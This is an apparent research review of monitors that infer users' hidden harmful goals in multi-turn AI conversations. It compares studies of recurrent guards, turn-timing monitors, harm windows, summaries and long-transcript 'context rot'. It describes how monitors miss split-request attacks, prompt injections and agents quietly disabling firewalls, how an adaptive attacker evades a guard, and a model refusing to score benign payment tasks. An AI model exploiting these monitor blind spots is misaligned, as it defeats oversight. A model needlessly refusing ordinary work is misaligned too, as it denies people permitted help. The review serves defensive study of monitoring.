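Models usually did worse after a history of changes than when given only the final request, in the studies that compared the two. This supports keeping a record of which requests are still in force, separate from everything the user has mentioned. The comparisons don't measure how accurately a monitor would infer a user's purpose. The simulated users also make changes easy to spot, for example by starting a correction with "Wait, I need to correct that", while a user whose purpose changes may never say so.

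An assistant and a monitor should treat a withdrawn request differently, so a monitor can't simply adopt an assistant's record. Suppose the user in the phone example writes that she thought about tracking her partner in return but has decided against it. An assistant should carry on as if she had never raised the idea. She has asked for nothing harmful, so a monitor that treated the remark as a current request would wrongly flag her. But the remark is still evidence. If people who go on to track a partner write such a remark three times as often as other users, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 3.

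## How well do monitors detect a hidden purpose in a full transcript?

A monitor has to infer a user's hidden purpose from what she asks and what the assistant does. In 2026, four groups of researchers tested monitors on conversations in which the user hid a purpose. The full transcript was available in each test, although some monitors read only part of it.

### A network with a memory

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor from the security vendor Highflame. A small language model turns each user message into an embedding. A recurrent network combines the embedding with its memory of earlier messages, and a classifier scores the conversation from the updated memory and the newest embedding. Unlike the Bayesian filter, the monitor doesn't need a list of goals or a switch rate. The network learned from 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious.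 The monitor reads each message only once and takes about 19 milliseconds per turn.

The test set contained 210 conversations in which someone tried to get past a model's safety training over several turns, and 800 harmless ones. The monitor's recall was 83% and its precision was 86%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.84. The two best open guard models, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, scored 0.67.

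These figures imply about 174 correct flags and 28 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5%. This monitor's F1 would be much lower if harm were rarer, as with the invented monitor described earlier. F1 can also rank monitors oddly. A monitor that flagged all 1,010 conversations would score 0.34, higher than the 0.19 scored by a commercial service that caught 11% of the attacks and rarely flagged anything harmless.

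The harmful conversations had a median of 7 turns and the harmless ones a median of 4, which may have helped the classifier. A network with a memory can learn roughly how many turns have passed. Longer conversations also give any monitor more chances to raise a flag. A monitor that flagged 5% of turns at random would flag 30% of 7-turn conversations and 19% of 4-turn ones.

The harmless and harmful conversations also came from different collections. The harmless ones included ordinary chats and requests to call software functions, while the harmful ones came from datasets of attacks. A classifier could therefore tell many of them apart by style or subject without tracking the user's purpose. Some of these collections also supplied training data, although Albrethsen and colleagues kept the test conversations out of it.

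They attribute the monitor's lead to its memory, but they don't compare it with the same network without memory. In their other test, on single-message attacks, where memory can't help, the monitor scored 0.98, against 0.59 for Llama Prompt Guard 2 and 0.78 for Granite Guardian. Its lead over Llama Prompt Guard 2 was larger there than on whole conversations, so much of the advantage may come from its training data or its reading of individual messages.

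### Distance from the declared purpose

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, show that conversation length can badly distort a test. In one existing dataset, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so counting turns gave a perfect AUC of 1. They built a benchmark of 1,200 conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are harmful, and half are harmless counterparts on the same topics.

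They use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for harm that builds up over several acceptable-looking turns. Their framework measures it with three signals:

- how far the conversation has moved from the purpose the user declared at the start,
- how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, and
- whether the assistant has become less likely to refuse.

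For the distance, the framework converts the declared purpose and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, *e*₀ and *e*ₜ, and calculates

distance = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ)

When the two embeddings point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the distance is zero. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, and people can discuss the same topic for different purposes. In the phone example, someone who wants to track her partner may ask only about location sharing and stay close to where she began. A frightened user who goes on to ask about changing the locks and finding a lawyer ends up much further away, although her purpose hasn't changed.

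The framework's own test gives this objection some support. A weighted sum of the three signals had an AUC of about 0.60 on the benchmark. On an expanded version with five kinds of harmful conversation, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance. When Mishra and colleagues searched for better weights, it rose to 0.78, and the best combination gave the distance no weight. However, they had designed two of the five kinds to defeat the distance measure. The benchmark also doesn't yet include the kind they call intent drift, which is the change the distance was meant to detect.

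The other signals had problems too. Harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie could score higher for accumulated information than harmful conversations about invented people. The signal for growing compliance used keywords to recognise refusals. Its labels matched those of the guard model Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 turns, no better than chance after adjusting for how often each label occurred. Yet this signal received 95% of the weight in the best combination, so it may have detected something other than growing compliance.

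A small recurrent network that combined the signals with other features, such as the length of each reply, did better. After training only on generated conversations, it reached an AUC of 0.92 on a set that mixed attacks written by people with ordinary chats of equal length. But when Mishra and colleagues left one kind of harmful conversation out of the training data and tested the network on it, the average AUC was only about 0.65, which is poor for a monitor that must detect purposes nobody listed in advance.

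### Would the next answer be enough?

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, ask at which turn the assistant's next answer would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the answer before the user receives it, then passes or blocks that answer. If *g* is the harmful goal and *x*ₜ is everything up to and including the answer at turn *t*, the correct turn to block is

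*t*\* = the first *t* at which *x*ₜ is sufficient for a capable person to achieve *g*

If this never happens, *t*\* is infinite. The same questions can lead to different values of *t*\* depending on the answers, because a vague answer may leave the user without an essential detail.

To train and test TurnGate, the researchers started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and computer security. An automated program pursued each harmful request over several turns, and a language model judged when the answers were sufficient. The same program pursued the harmless requests in the same way. These use much of the same technical vocabulary but have a safe aim. Each request has 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

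This matching makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising alarming words or the style of a particular source. In one harmless conversation, a user asks three questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. TurnGate passed all three answers, while three other monitors blocked the conversation, each at a different turn.

The table shows the percentage of harmless conversations that each monitor left alone and what it did with the harmful ones.

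| Monitor | Harmless, never blocked | Harmful, blocked at *t*\* | Harmful, blocked earlier | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |
| TurnGate before its final training stage | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and next answer | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |

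TurnGate prevented the final answer in 82% of harmful conversations, but about half of those blocks came too early. Its final training stage, reinforcement learning, reduced misses by 20 percentage points. About 13 of those points came from blocking too early, and only 7 from blocking at the right turn.

Shen and colleagues summarise these results with an "F1" of 0.70. This is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations the monitor leaves alone and a score for the harmful ones, which gives partial credit for early blocks. For example, blocking at turn 2 when *t*\* is 4 earns half a point. The 0.70 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.84 in *DeepContext*.

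They argue that a monitor needs to see the answer to judge whether it completes the harm. The logic is convincing, but the two GPT-5.2 monitors don't demonstrate the benefit. The one that saw the answers missed far more harm than the one that didn't, though it blocked about half as many harmless conversations. The two monitors also followed different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the answer.

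TurnGate did much worse on an unfamiliar subject. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the harmful conversations about computer security, compared with 21% after training on that subject. When it was trained on computer security and tested on chemistry, misses rose from 12% to 41%. The miss rate more than doubled in both cases, though Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate. They also let an automated attacker react to TurnGate's blocks. The attacker succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and in almost 68% after five.

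The rule concerns the answer, but the label still depends on the user's goal. The researchers set *t*\* to infinity for every conversation that began with a harmless request. Suppose a frightened user and a tracker both ask the four phone questions and receive the same explanation of how sharing could stay on unnoticed. Under these labels, the monitor should block the answer to the tracker and allow the answer to the frightened user, which is impossible if their transcripts are identical.

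### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues also study timing. They define harm by the assistant's actions, because a request causes no damage until the assistant acts on it. Their harm window opens when the assistant first commits to any harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that completes the user's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window, including the messages at either end.

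In one conversation, with messages numbered 0 to 71, the user is trying to steal a company's financial data. At message 14 the assistant drafts an email that asks employees for their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. The window for flagging the conversation opens there, because an unsent draft does no harm. The assistant later logs in with a stolen password, and at message 68 it sends the financial data to the attacker. A first flag at message 14 is therefore too early, one at message 25 or 68 earns credit, and one at message 71 is too late.

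Most windows are much shorter than these 44 messages. The median is 10 messages for split requests and 2 for prompt injections.

For split requests, the researchers started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that an earlier dataset had already divided into series of user messages. The language model Gemma 4 generated the assistant's side of each conversation and simulated the results of every tool call. The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including harder versions of the harmful tasks, 2,828 prompt injection cases and 1,644 conversations in which the assistant refuses.

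Another language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the message where each split-request window starts. The source dataset marks only the request that makes the overall goal achievable, and the assistant had often done something harmful before that request. This happened partly because Gemma 4 had seen the user's goal and sometimes acted on it early.

The boundary is partly a matter of judgement. In 27 of 40 sampled conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol chose exactly the same opening message as Claude Opus 5. In most of the other 13, the two models disagreed about whether an action was concretely harmful at all. No person labelled these windows.

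### High AUCs and badly timed flags

The researchers kept each monitor within the 10% false-positive limit described earlier. They measured how many harmful conversations each monitor flagged at any time, and how many it first flagged inside the window. They chose the best threshold for each measure separately.

The table gives results for five monitors that all used Gemma 4. The last column is for prompt injections, and the others are for split requests.

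| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall | First flag in window | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant message | Assistant's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Full history | Intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Full history | Assistant's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotations extracted from the history | Quoted passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |
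| User messages and tool results | Probability of a harmful goal | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 |

Monitors can have a high AUC on split requests and still often fail to place their first flag inside the window. Even a model with 2 billion parameters kept an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the full history. The monitor with the highest AUC placed its first flag inside the window in only one in six harmful conversations. The best of the five monitors on this measure, which extracts quotations and then scores them, did so in about half.

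These window scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless conversations they used to check the budget. When they chose the thresholds on separate conversations, the Gemma monitors' scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

A monitor with no history reached an AUC of 0.90, which is surprising because each request is supposed to look harmless on its own. This is probably because the monitor reads the assistant's messages, and an action such as sending a deceptive email is recognisably harmful whatever the user said before. In 312 of the 512 conversations with a labelled window in the main set, the assistant committed to something harmful before it reached the user's final goal. The test therefore includes many cases that are easier to detect than a task whose every step looks innocent.

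### Why the flags came early

Almost all the badly timed flags came before the window opened. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that many marked preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation.

Part of the problem is the rule for giving credit. The monitor that rates the intent of all the tasks also scores user messages, and it often flagged the request immediately before the assistant's first harmful commitment. With an adjustment for these early flags, it did about as well as the monitor that reads the same history but rates only the assistant's action. Starting the window for credit four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

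An early flag can be correct when a monitor is judging intent. If a user openly states a harmful aim and the assistant begins to act on it several messages later, a flag on the statement scores nothing, even though it identifies the goal correctly. A flag on the first message of the financial data case would also count as early, but it would be a guess, because the user had only asked for information about the company's website. The window score alone therefore can't show whether an early flag was a guess or was based on evidence of the user's goal.

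In the prompt injection conversations, the user's goal is always harmless, and what varies is whether the assistant obeys the planted instruction. A monitor that judged the user's goal perfectly would score the two groups alike, so its AUC would be 0.5. But when the monitor was asked about intent across the full history, any threshold that flagged some conversations also flagged at least 63% of those in which the assistant had ignored the instruction, even though the users were harmless. The monitor was probably reacting to the planted text itself. Asking about the assistant's current action avoided this problem, because the two groups differ in the assistant's behaviour.

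### Flags on requests that the assistant refused

To see how monitors handle refusals, the researchers copied harmful conversations up to a chosen point and replaced the rest with a refusal. In one version, the assistant refuses at the point where it would first have committed to harm. Since no harmful action follows, they count any flag on that version as a false positive.

The monitors that rate actions gave these conversations lower scores than the originals, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91 across ten language models. Most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, far above the 10% budget. The monitor that rates the intent of the tasks gave the refusal itself an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with every model except the smallest.

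These flags are errors if the monitor's job is to stop harmful actions, because the refusal has already prevented the harm. But a monitor that estimates the user's goal should remain suspicious, because the imagined user has the same goal in both versions and has sent the same messages up to the refusal. The refusal itself is no further evidence against her. Such a monitor could also wrongly flag a frightened user whose question about phones the assistant should have answered.

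### What the four tests have in common

The researchers labeled each user's intent based on the dataset the conversation came from, the template that produced it or the request that started it. Every label is definite, but nobody knows whether real users who send similar messages have those goals. The matched conversations from Shen and colleagues come closest to testing this because they share vocabulary and style, but the harmless users still ask for different things. None of the tests measures how often a tracker and a frightened user would write the same words.

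Language models or templates also wrote most of the harmful conversations. Such text may be more regular than real messages, and simulated customers in an earlier example wrote several times as much as real customers. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes an exception, MHJ, a dataset of 537 multi-turn attacks that people wrote, and Albrethsen and colleagues included 35 of these in their test. But someone who writes an attack as an assignment may write differently from someone who wants the answer for their own use.

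The choice of conversations can matter more than the choice of monitor. An 8-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 36% of the attacks in Albrethsen and colleagues' test and missed 79% of the harmful conversations in Shen and colleagues' test. A much smaller version had an AUC of 0.997 on the human-written attacks used by Mishra and colleagues. The measures differ, but no single result establishes how well the guard detects hidden intent in general.

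Harmful conversations made up 21% of the test in *DeepContext*, half of the matched datasets and two-thirds of the prompt injection cases. Harm is far rarer in ordinary use, so the base-rate problem described earlier applies. Even with the 10% limit on false alarms, a monitor could wrongly flag 100,000 of every million harmless conversations.

Finally, the tests contain hardly any users whose goals change. Albrethsen and colleagues use "intent drift" for a gradual move from legitimate questions towards an attack, but people who set out to attack a model have that aim from the start. The harmful users in the datasets by Shen and colleagues and by Pramod and colleagues also have one fixed goal. In the terms used here, these are cases of late disclosure.

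A monitor trained on such conversations can learn to always treat harmless-looking questions before a harmful request as preparation. It would then misread a user who asked them out of fear and decided only later to track her partner. The tests also don't include users who give up a harmful goal, so they can't show how quickly a monitor's suspicion would fall after a user did so.

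## What is lost when a transcript is long, cut or summarised?

The tests of hidden purposes used complete and mostly short transcripts. In deployment, a monitor may get only part of a conversation, or far more text than it can use well. Evidence is then lost because it is missing from the input, or because it doesn't affect the monitor's score when it should. A better model or a clearer instruction can reduce only the second kind of loss.

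Input limits are a common cause of the first kind. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a classifier that reads only the latest 24 turns of a conversation and at most 256 tokens (about 190 words) of each. Few conversations have more than 24 turns, so in ordinary use the limit on each turn probably removes more text, such as most of a pasted letter from a lawyer.

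The material a monitor receives also depends on who runs it. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories in which a user spreads a hateful meaning over several requests that look harmless. Only a service that keeps the whole session can monitor the requests as they arrive. A website where someone later posts the story has to judge the finished pictures.

*The Oversight Gap* shows the second kind of loss in its tests on leaked customer data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% on these cases, while nine language models averaged 61%, where chance was 50%. The models already had the evidence in their input, and adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average from 59% to 84% for the seven models tested both ways.

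### Two clues far apart

Suppose a user sends 35 messages about phones and household matters. In message 3, she mentions that she is setting up her partner's phone. In message 35, she asks whether location sharing could stay on without showing a notification. Setting up a partner's phone is ordinary, and a frightened user might ask the later question about her own phone. Together, the two messages suggest that she wants to secretly track her partner's phone.

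In invented numbers, 40% of trackers and 20% of other users make the remark in message 3, a likelihood ratio of 2. The later question comes from 10% of trackers and 2% of others, a ratio of 5. But harmless users who are setting up a partner's phone hardly ever ask it. If only 0.5% of them do, compared with 10% of trackers who made the same remark, the ratio for both messages together is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.005) = 40

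rather than 2 × 5 = 10. Starting from a 1% probability of the harmful goal, and ignoring the other messages and the switch step, a ratio of 5 raises the belief to 5%, a ratio of 10 to 9%, and a ratio of 40 to 29%.

The table compares four ways to handle a long conversation. A sliding window contains the latest messages and moves forward with each new one. Chunks are separate blocks of messages, which the monitor scores one by one, keeping the highest score. Windows and chunks are both ten messages long here. A language model rewrites the running summary after every message, and the monitor reads it together with the newest message.

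| Method | Evidence it keeps | Evidence it destroys | Ratio at message 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message, in order | None, though the monitor may overlook some | 40 |
| Sliding window | Recent messages and the links between them | Anything older, such as a purpose declared at the start | 5 |
| Separate chunks | Every message, and links within a chunk | Links between chunks, and slow change across them | 5 |
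| Running summary | Whatever seemed relevant when the model wrote it | Exact wording, and details that matter only later | 40 or 5 |

If a monitor scores a sliding window of ten messages after every message, any two clues fewer than ten messages apart will appear together in at least one window. Splitting the transcript into non-overlapping chunks can separate even neighbouring messages. If the chunk boundaries are unrelated to the clues, two clues *d* messages apart fall in the same chunk of *W* messages with probability 1 − *d*/*W*. For clues four messages apart and chunks of ten, this probability is 60%.

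Each chunk also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag 55% of harmless transcripts with 40 chunks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a related problem with monitors that check a model's written reasoning step by step, where a flag on any step counts against the whole. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3% of the sound reasoning, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 82%. On average, the monitors were slightly less accurate and missed more faults than when they read the complete reasoning at once. But they had to judge each step without seeing what followed, so the division into steps may not be the only cause.

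A running summary can lose a detail before its importance is clear. At message 3, nothing suggests that who owns the phone will matter 32 messages later. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping that detail, the detail has only a 20% chance of surviving the next 31 rewrites. Once it is dropped, the monitor can't recover it from the summary. A summary may also replace the user's words with an interpretation. If it describes her as worried about being tracked, the monitor will interpret her later messages accordingly, and won't have her original words to check the description against.

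A monitor that carries forward only a score, as the Bayesian filter and CUSUM do, also loses the reason message 3 counted as weak evidence. It can still multiply the separate ratios to get 10, but without that reason it can't detect that message 35 makes the earlier remark more important.

Rereading the full transcript avoids these losses, but it takes a lot of computation. A language model compares each token with the others in the input, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) calculates that rereading the history at every turn makes the total computation grow with the cube of the number of turns. A conversation twice as long then needs about eight times as much, although a system that stores and reuses earlier calculations can reduce this.

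*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that in real conversations, models given a reduced history often answer about as well as models given all of it. This isn't a good reason to shorten the history a monitor gets. An assistant can answer message 35 without information about whose phone it is, but the monitor needs that information to judge the user's goal.

### Tests that vary the monitor's view

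Two tests from 2026 varied how much of a user's side of a conversation a monitor read at once, and got opposite results. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains harmful computer tasks divided into steps that each look harmless. Guard models read the first step, then the first two, and so on. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of tasks from one step, 12% from two, 22% from three and 27% from all of them. The smallest Qwen3Guard model's rate rose from 2% to 17%, and much larger versions did hardly any better.

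These results support reading the steps of a split request together, although the best guard still missed 73% of the tasks. The rates cover only harmful tasks, so some of the increase could come from guards flagging long inputs more readily, which would also raise their false-positive rates.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compares its 537 human-written attacks with 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat. Its detector adds the compliant reply "Sure" to the user's text and calculates how a language model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more probable. It then measures how closely the direction of this change matches the direction typical of unsafe requests. The researchers slid windows of different sizes over the user's messages and kept the highest score. They also scored all the messages joined into one text. The table gives the AUC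 for two language models.

| User messages read together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

With Llama, detection was worse on joined messages than on single ones. The difference was larger in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the joined text. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal from the few unsafe ones. With Qwen, the joined text did best, but every result was close to chance.

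The one-message version still reads every user message and loses only the links between them. So the Llama result could mean that most of these attacks contained at least one revealing message, or that this detector can't use those links. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers derived the unsafe direction from single requests. The researchers counted all the WildChat conversations as harmless, although some contained attack templates.

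Thresholds didn't carry over between collections either. A threshold for three-message windows flagged 9% of generated harmless conversations, most of them two turns long, but 91% of real harmless conversations. The real conversations were longer and more varied in content, so length may explain only part of the failure.

### After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity

Transcripts of AI coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. In May 2026, Martin and Roger tested monitors on these transcripts in *Classifier Context Rot*. In one test, they took a harmless transcript and edited one of the agent's actions to include a malicious command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address. In a harder test, they placed harmless coding sessions before transcripts in which an agent subtly disables a firewall.

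The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each checked the transcript for a harmful action, and the researchers adjusted each model's instruction until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure that rate precisely, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths.

In the harder test, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they read the original transcript alone. These multiples don't show which monitor was best, because each depends on how often that monitor missed the actions in the original transcript. A monitor whose misses rise from 1% to 30% has a multiple of 30, but it still catches more than one whose misses rise from 40% to 80%.

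When harmless text came before and after the dangerous transcript, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. The models could usually detect an obvious malicious command if the transcript ended just after it, so when they missed such a command in a longer transcript, they overlooked text they were able to judge.

Martin and Roger therefore followed every tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. This helped with obvious commands, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens on each side. Scoring the transcript at several points also helped, because the monitor could judge an action while it was still recent. Training GPT-4.1 on examples with inserted commands greatly improved its detection of similar commands, but led to no statistically significant improvement on the harder test with harmless text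 in front.

### Harmless runs with higher scores

A long transcript can also make a monitor suspicious of everything. In the workshop paper *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. Monitors saw the agent's actions and their results, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In harmful runs, the agent paid an address nearly identical to the correct one, paid the wrong person, split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, or broke a rule about which funds to use. Each harmful run had a counterpart without the violation. The researchers lengthened runs by adding searches of emails and files, to more than 50,000 tokens in the longest group.

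Their main measure is the suspicion gap,

Δ = mean score of harmful runs − mean score of harmless runs

Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless runs higher than harmful ones, so the gap (harmful minus harmless) was negative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in the longest runs. The gap doesn't capture every increase in false alarms, because if length raised all scores by one point, the gap would stay the same while a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag more harmless runs.

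The remedy is to split the work between two language models. The first reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts in neutral terms, without judging them. The second sees only this list, called a ledger, and gives the score. With the ledger, the gap for Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens.

For payments to the wrong person and broken rules about funds, the standard monitor's gap was small at every length, so length was not its only problem. Its general instruction stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which may have contributed. The ledger's first stage had a separate instruction for each kind of violation, stating which facts to extract. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model what to look for, as the added sentence did in *The Oversight Gap*, rather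 than from shortening the text.

The ledger also avoided refusals. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to score at least 80% of the divided payments at every length, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering. But the ledger's neutral wording sometimes kept the second model from detecting that the payments formed a harmful pattern. The ledger did little to improve the performance of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on the more complex violations.

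### Which findings should apply to users?

Both studies monitor AI agents, not users. The agents' harmful acts are mostly definite events in long records, while a user's goal may become clear only from several remarks. Conversations with users are also much shorter. The median in the collections described earlier was one or two turns, so few would reach 30,000 tokens, or about 23,000 words. Longer records arise when users paste in documents, assistants use tools for hours, or a service combines several conversations.

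The finding most likely to apply to monitoring users is that a monitor can overlook decisive text it has received. This failure comes from how language models use long inputs, and similar models monitor users. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, including in a test with questions about a chat history. They work for Chroma, which sells search technology for AI systems and so has an interest in the result. The multiples of 2 to 30 come from particular transcripts and actions, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for users.

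Only some models get worse as transcripts get longer. One part of *The Oversight Gap* tested seven models as monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, giving them a second run and a rule for comparing the two. Two models declined, by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or improved.

The content of the extra text also matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) asked models to look up a value in inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy depended less on length than on whether the input contained statements that competed with the evidence. A single statement that gave a different value for the same item made the loss 9 to 110 times larger. Intent drift can create such competition because the user's statement of her old goal stays in the transcript beside the new one. One outdated explanation might therefore confuse a monitor more than twenty messages about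 recipes would, although looking up a value is much simpler than inferring a goal.

Long harmless conversations may make monitors suspicious of users, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from one kind of task with artificially lengthened runs. If the effect carries over to such conversations, it would be hardest on people who have a lot to explain, such as a frightened user who describes months of a partner's behaviour.

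The remedies will probably carry over only in part. More frequent scoring would help if a user states a harmful aim in one message, but it can't strengthen evidence that is weak in every message. Reminders and ledgers depend on knowing what to look for. A ledger for the phone example could record whose phone it is, who uses it and whether that person has agreed. Someone would have to choose such facts for each kind of harm.

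No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well a monitor can still judge a user's intent when a running summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation. The closest evidence comes from a monitor by Pramod and colleagues that scores quotations extracted from the history. It did at least as well as rating the assistant's current action from the full history. But that monitor could select quotations with access to the later messages, whereas a running summary is written before anyone knows which remarks will matter.

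## What do services learn by linking conversations and accounts?

A company that runs a chatbot usually has more than one transcript per person. It may have months of conversations under one account, and an email or network address that ties that account to another. Linking these records can give the monitor evidence that no single transcript contains.

### More evidence per person

Suppose the user with the four questions about location sharing asks each one in a separate chat. If the monitor starts every chat with the same 1% initial probability of a harmful goal and 2% switch rate as before, the probabilities after the four questions are 3%, 6%, 8% and 13%. If it carries the probability over from one chat to the next, the final figure is 67%, the same as when all four questions came in one conversation.

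Linking a user's conversations gives a service more messages to draw on. Most conversations are too short for weak evidence to add up, but someone who opens ten short chats in a month may send as many messages as one long conversation contains.

Old evidence should count for less, however, because a goal is more likely to have changed after three weeks than after three minutes. Suppose the monitor uses the earlier rates for switching to a harmful goal (2%) and giving one up (10%), and the user is silent for four weeks. If the monitor applies these rates once a week, a 67% belief that the user has a harmful goal falls to 47%. If it applies them once a day, the belief falls to 18%. How often it should apply them depends on how long people keep harmful goals, which is as hard to measure as the switch rate.

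Linking can also go wrong in two ways. First, it can merge different people, because couples and families share accounts and devices. In an earlier example, a remark about setting up a partner's phone and a later question about unnoticed sharing together raised the belief from 1% to 29%. But if one partner made the remark and the other, who is afraid, asked the question, the combination isn't evidence about either of them. Read separately, the messages raise the belief to 2% for the first person and 5% for the second.

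The opposite error is to split one person in two. A second account starts with an empty history, so the monitor returns to its initial belief. If it thinks the accounts belong to the same person with probability *q*, it can use part of the old evidence. Let *L*₁ be the likelihood ratio of everything in the old account and *L*₂ that of everything in the new one. If most people are harmless and a harmful goal doesn't itself make a second account more likely, the combined ratio is about

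*L* = *L*₂ × (1 + *q* × (*L*₁ − 1))

When *L*₁ = 30 and the new account adds no information, a 1% belief rises to 23% if the link is certain, to 14% if the link has a probability of 50%, and to only 4% if it has a probability of 10%. When nothing links the accounts, the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for pooled answers applies.

### A test on users instead of prompts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a monitor gains by judging a user's requests together. They had a language model rewrite existing questions about biology and computer security into more harmful ones on the same topics. They kept only the questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and several strong models answered the same way. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on computer security.

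Other models then split the refused questions, and the original questions that assistants readily answer, into series of smaller requests. The monitor had to classify a request by the kind of question it came from. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, did little better than chance on single requests, with an AUC of 0.60. Training on a fifth of the data raised its AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then moved from single requests to users. Their monitor works in four steps:

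1. The trained guard model scores each request by itself.
2. The monitor keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, whichever session they came from.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the monitor flags the user and the service refuses further requests.

This buffer holds the most suspicious requests, however old they are, whereas a sliding window holds only the most recent ones. In the test, each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests.

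With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Models that reason better over a list apparently gain more from being given one.

Even the larger gain is modest for the amount of evidence available. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests followed two bell curves of equal width, and the scores were independent, adding up ten scores per user would raise an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.99. The simulated harmful users also sent harmless requests, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Every classifier tested produced considerably more false positives when only a small share of a user's requests was harmful.

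The buffer can also misrepresent ordinary users, because it selects what looks bad. A frightened user may write at length about her partner's behaviour and ask a handful of questions about hidden tracking. The buffer would keep the questions and could discard the messages that explain them. A harmless history of 400 requests would fill the buffer with 30 alarming lines if the guard model wrongly flagged 7.5% of them.

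The researchers drew each simulated user's requests at random, so their test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise the goal of a real person whose requests build on one another. They also assumed that one person uses one stable account.

### What companies do now

*Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to look for patterns across many users. A language model summarises each conversation, then the system groups similar summaries into clusters and describes each cluster without identifying details. Staff see the clusters rather than the chats, but a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts for safety investigations. Anthropic used the system to find a network of accounts that produced spam with similar prompts, although no single conversation broke the rules.

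In 2025 Anthropic also described a monitor for assistants that operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. This can expose harm that is visible only across many interactions, such as a click farm, where each click is ordinary. But the second stage can use only the details that the first one kept, which is the same weakness that running summaries have, as described earlier.

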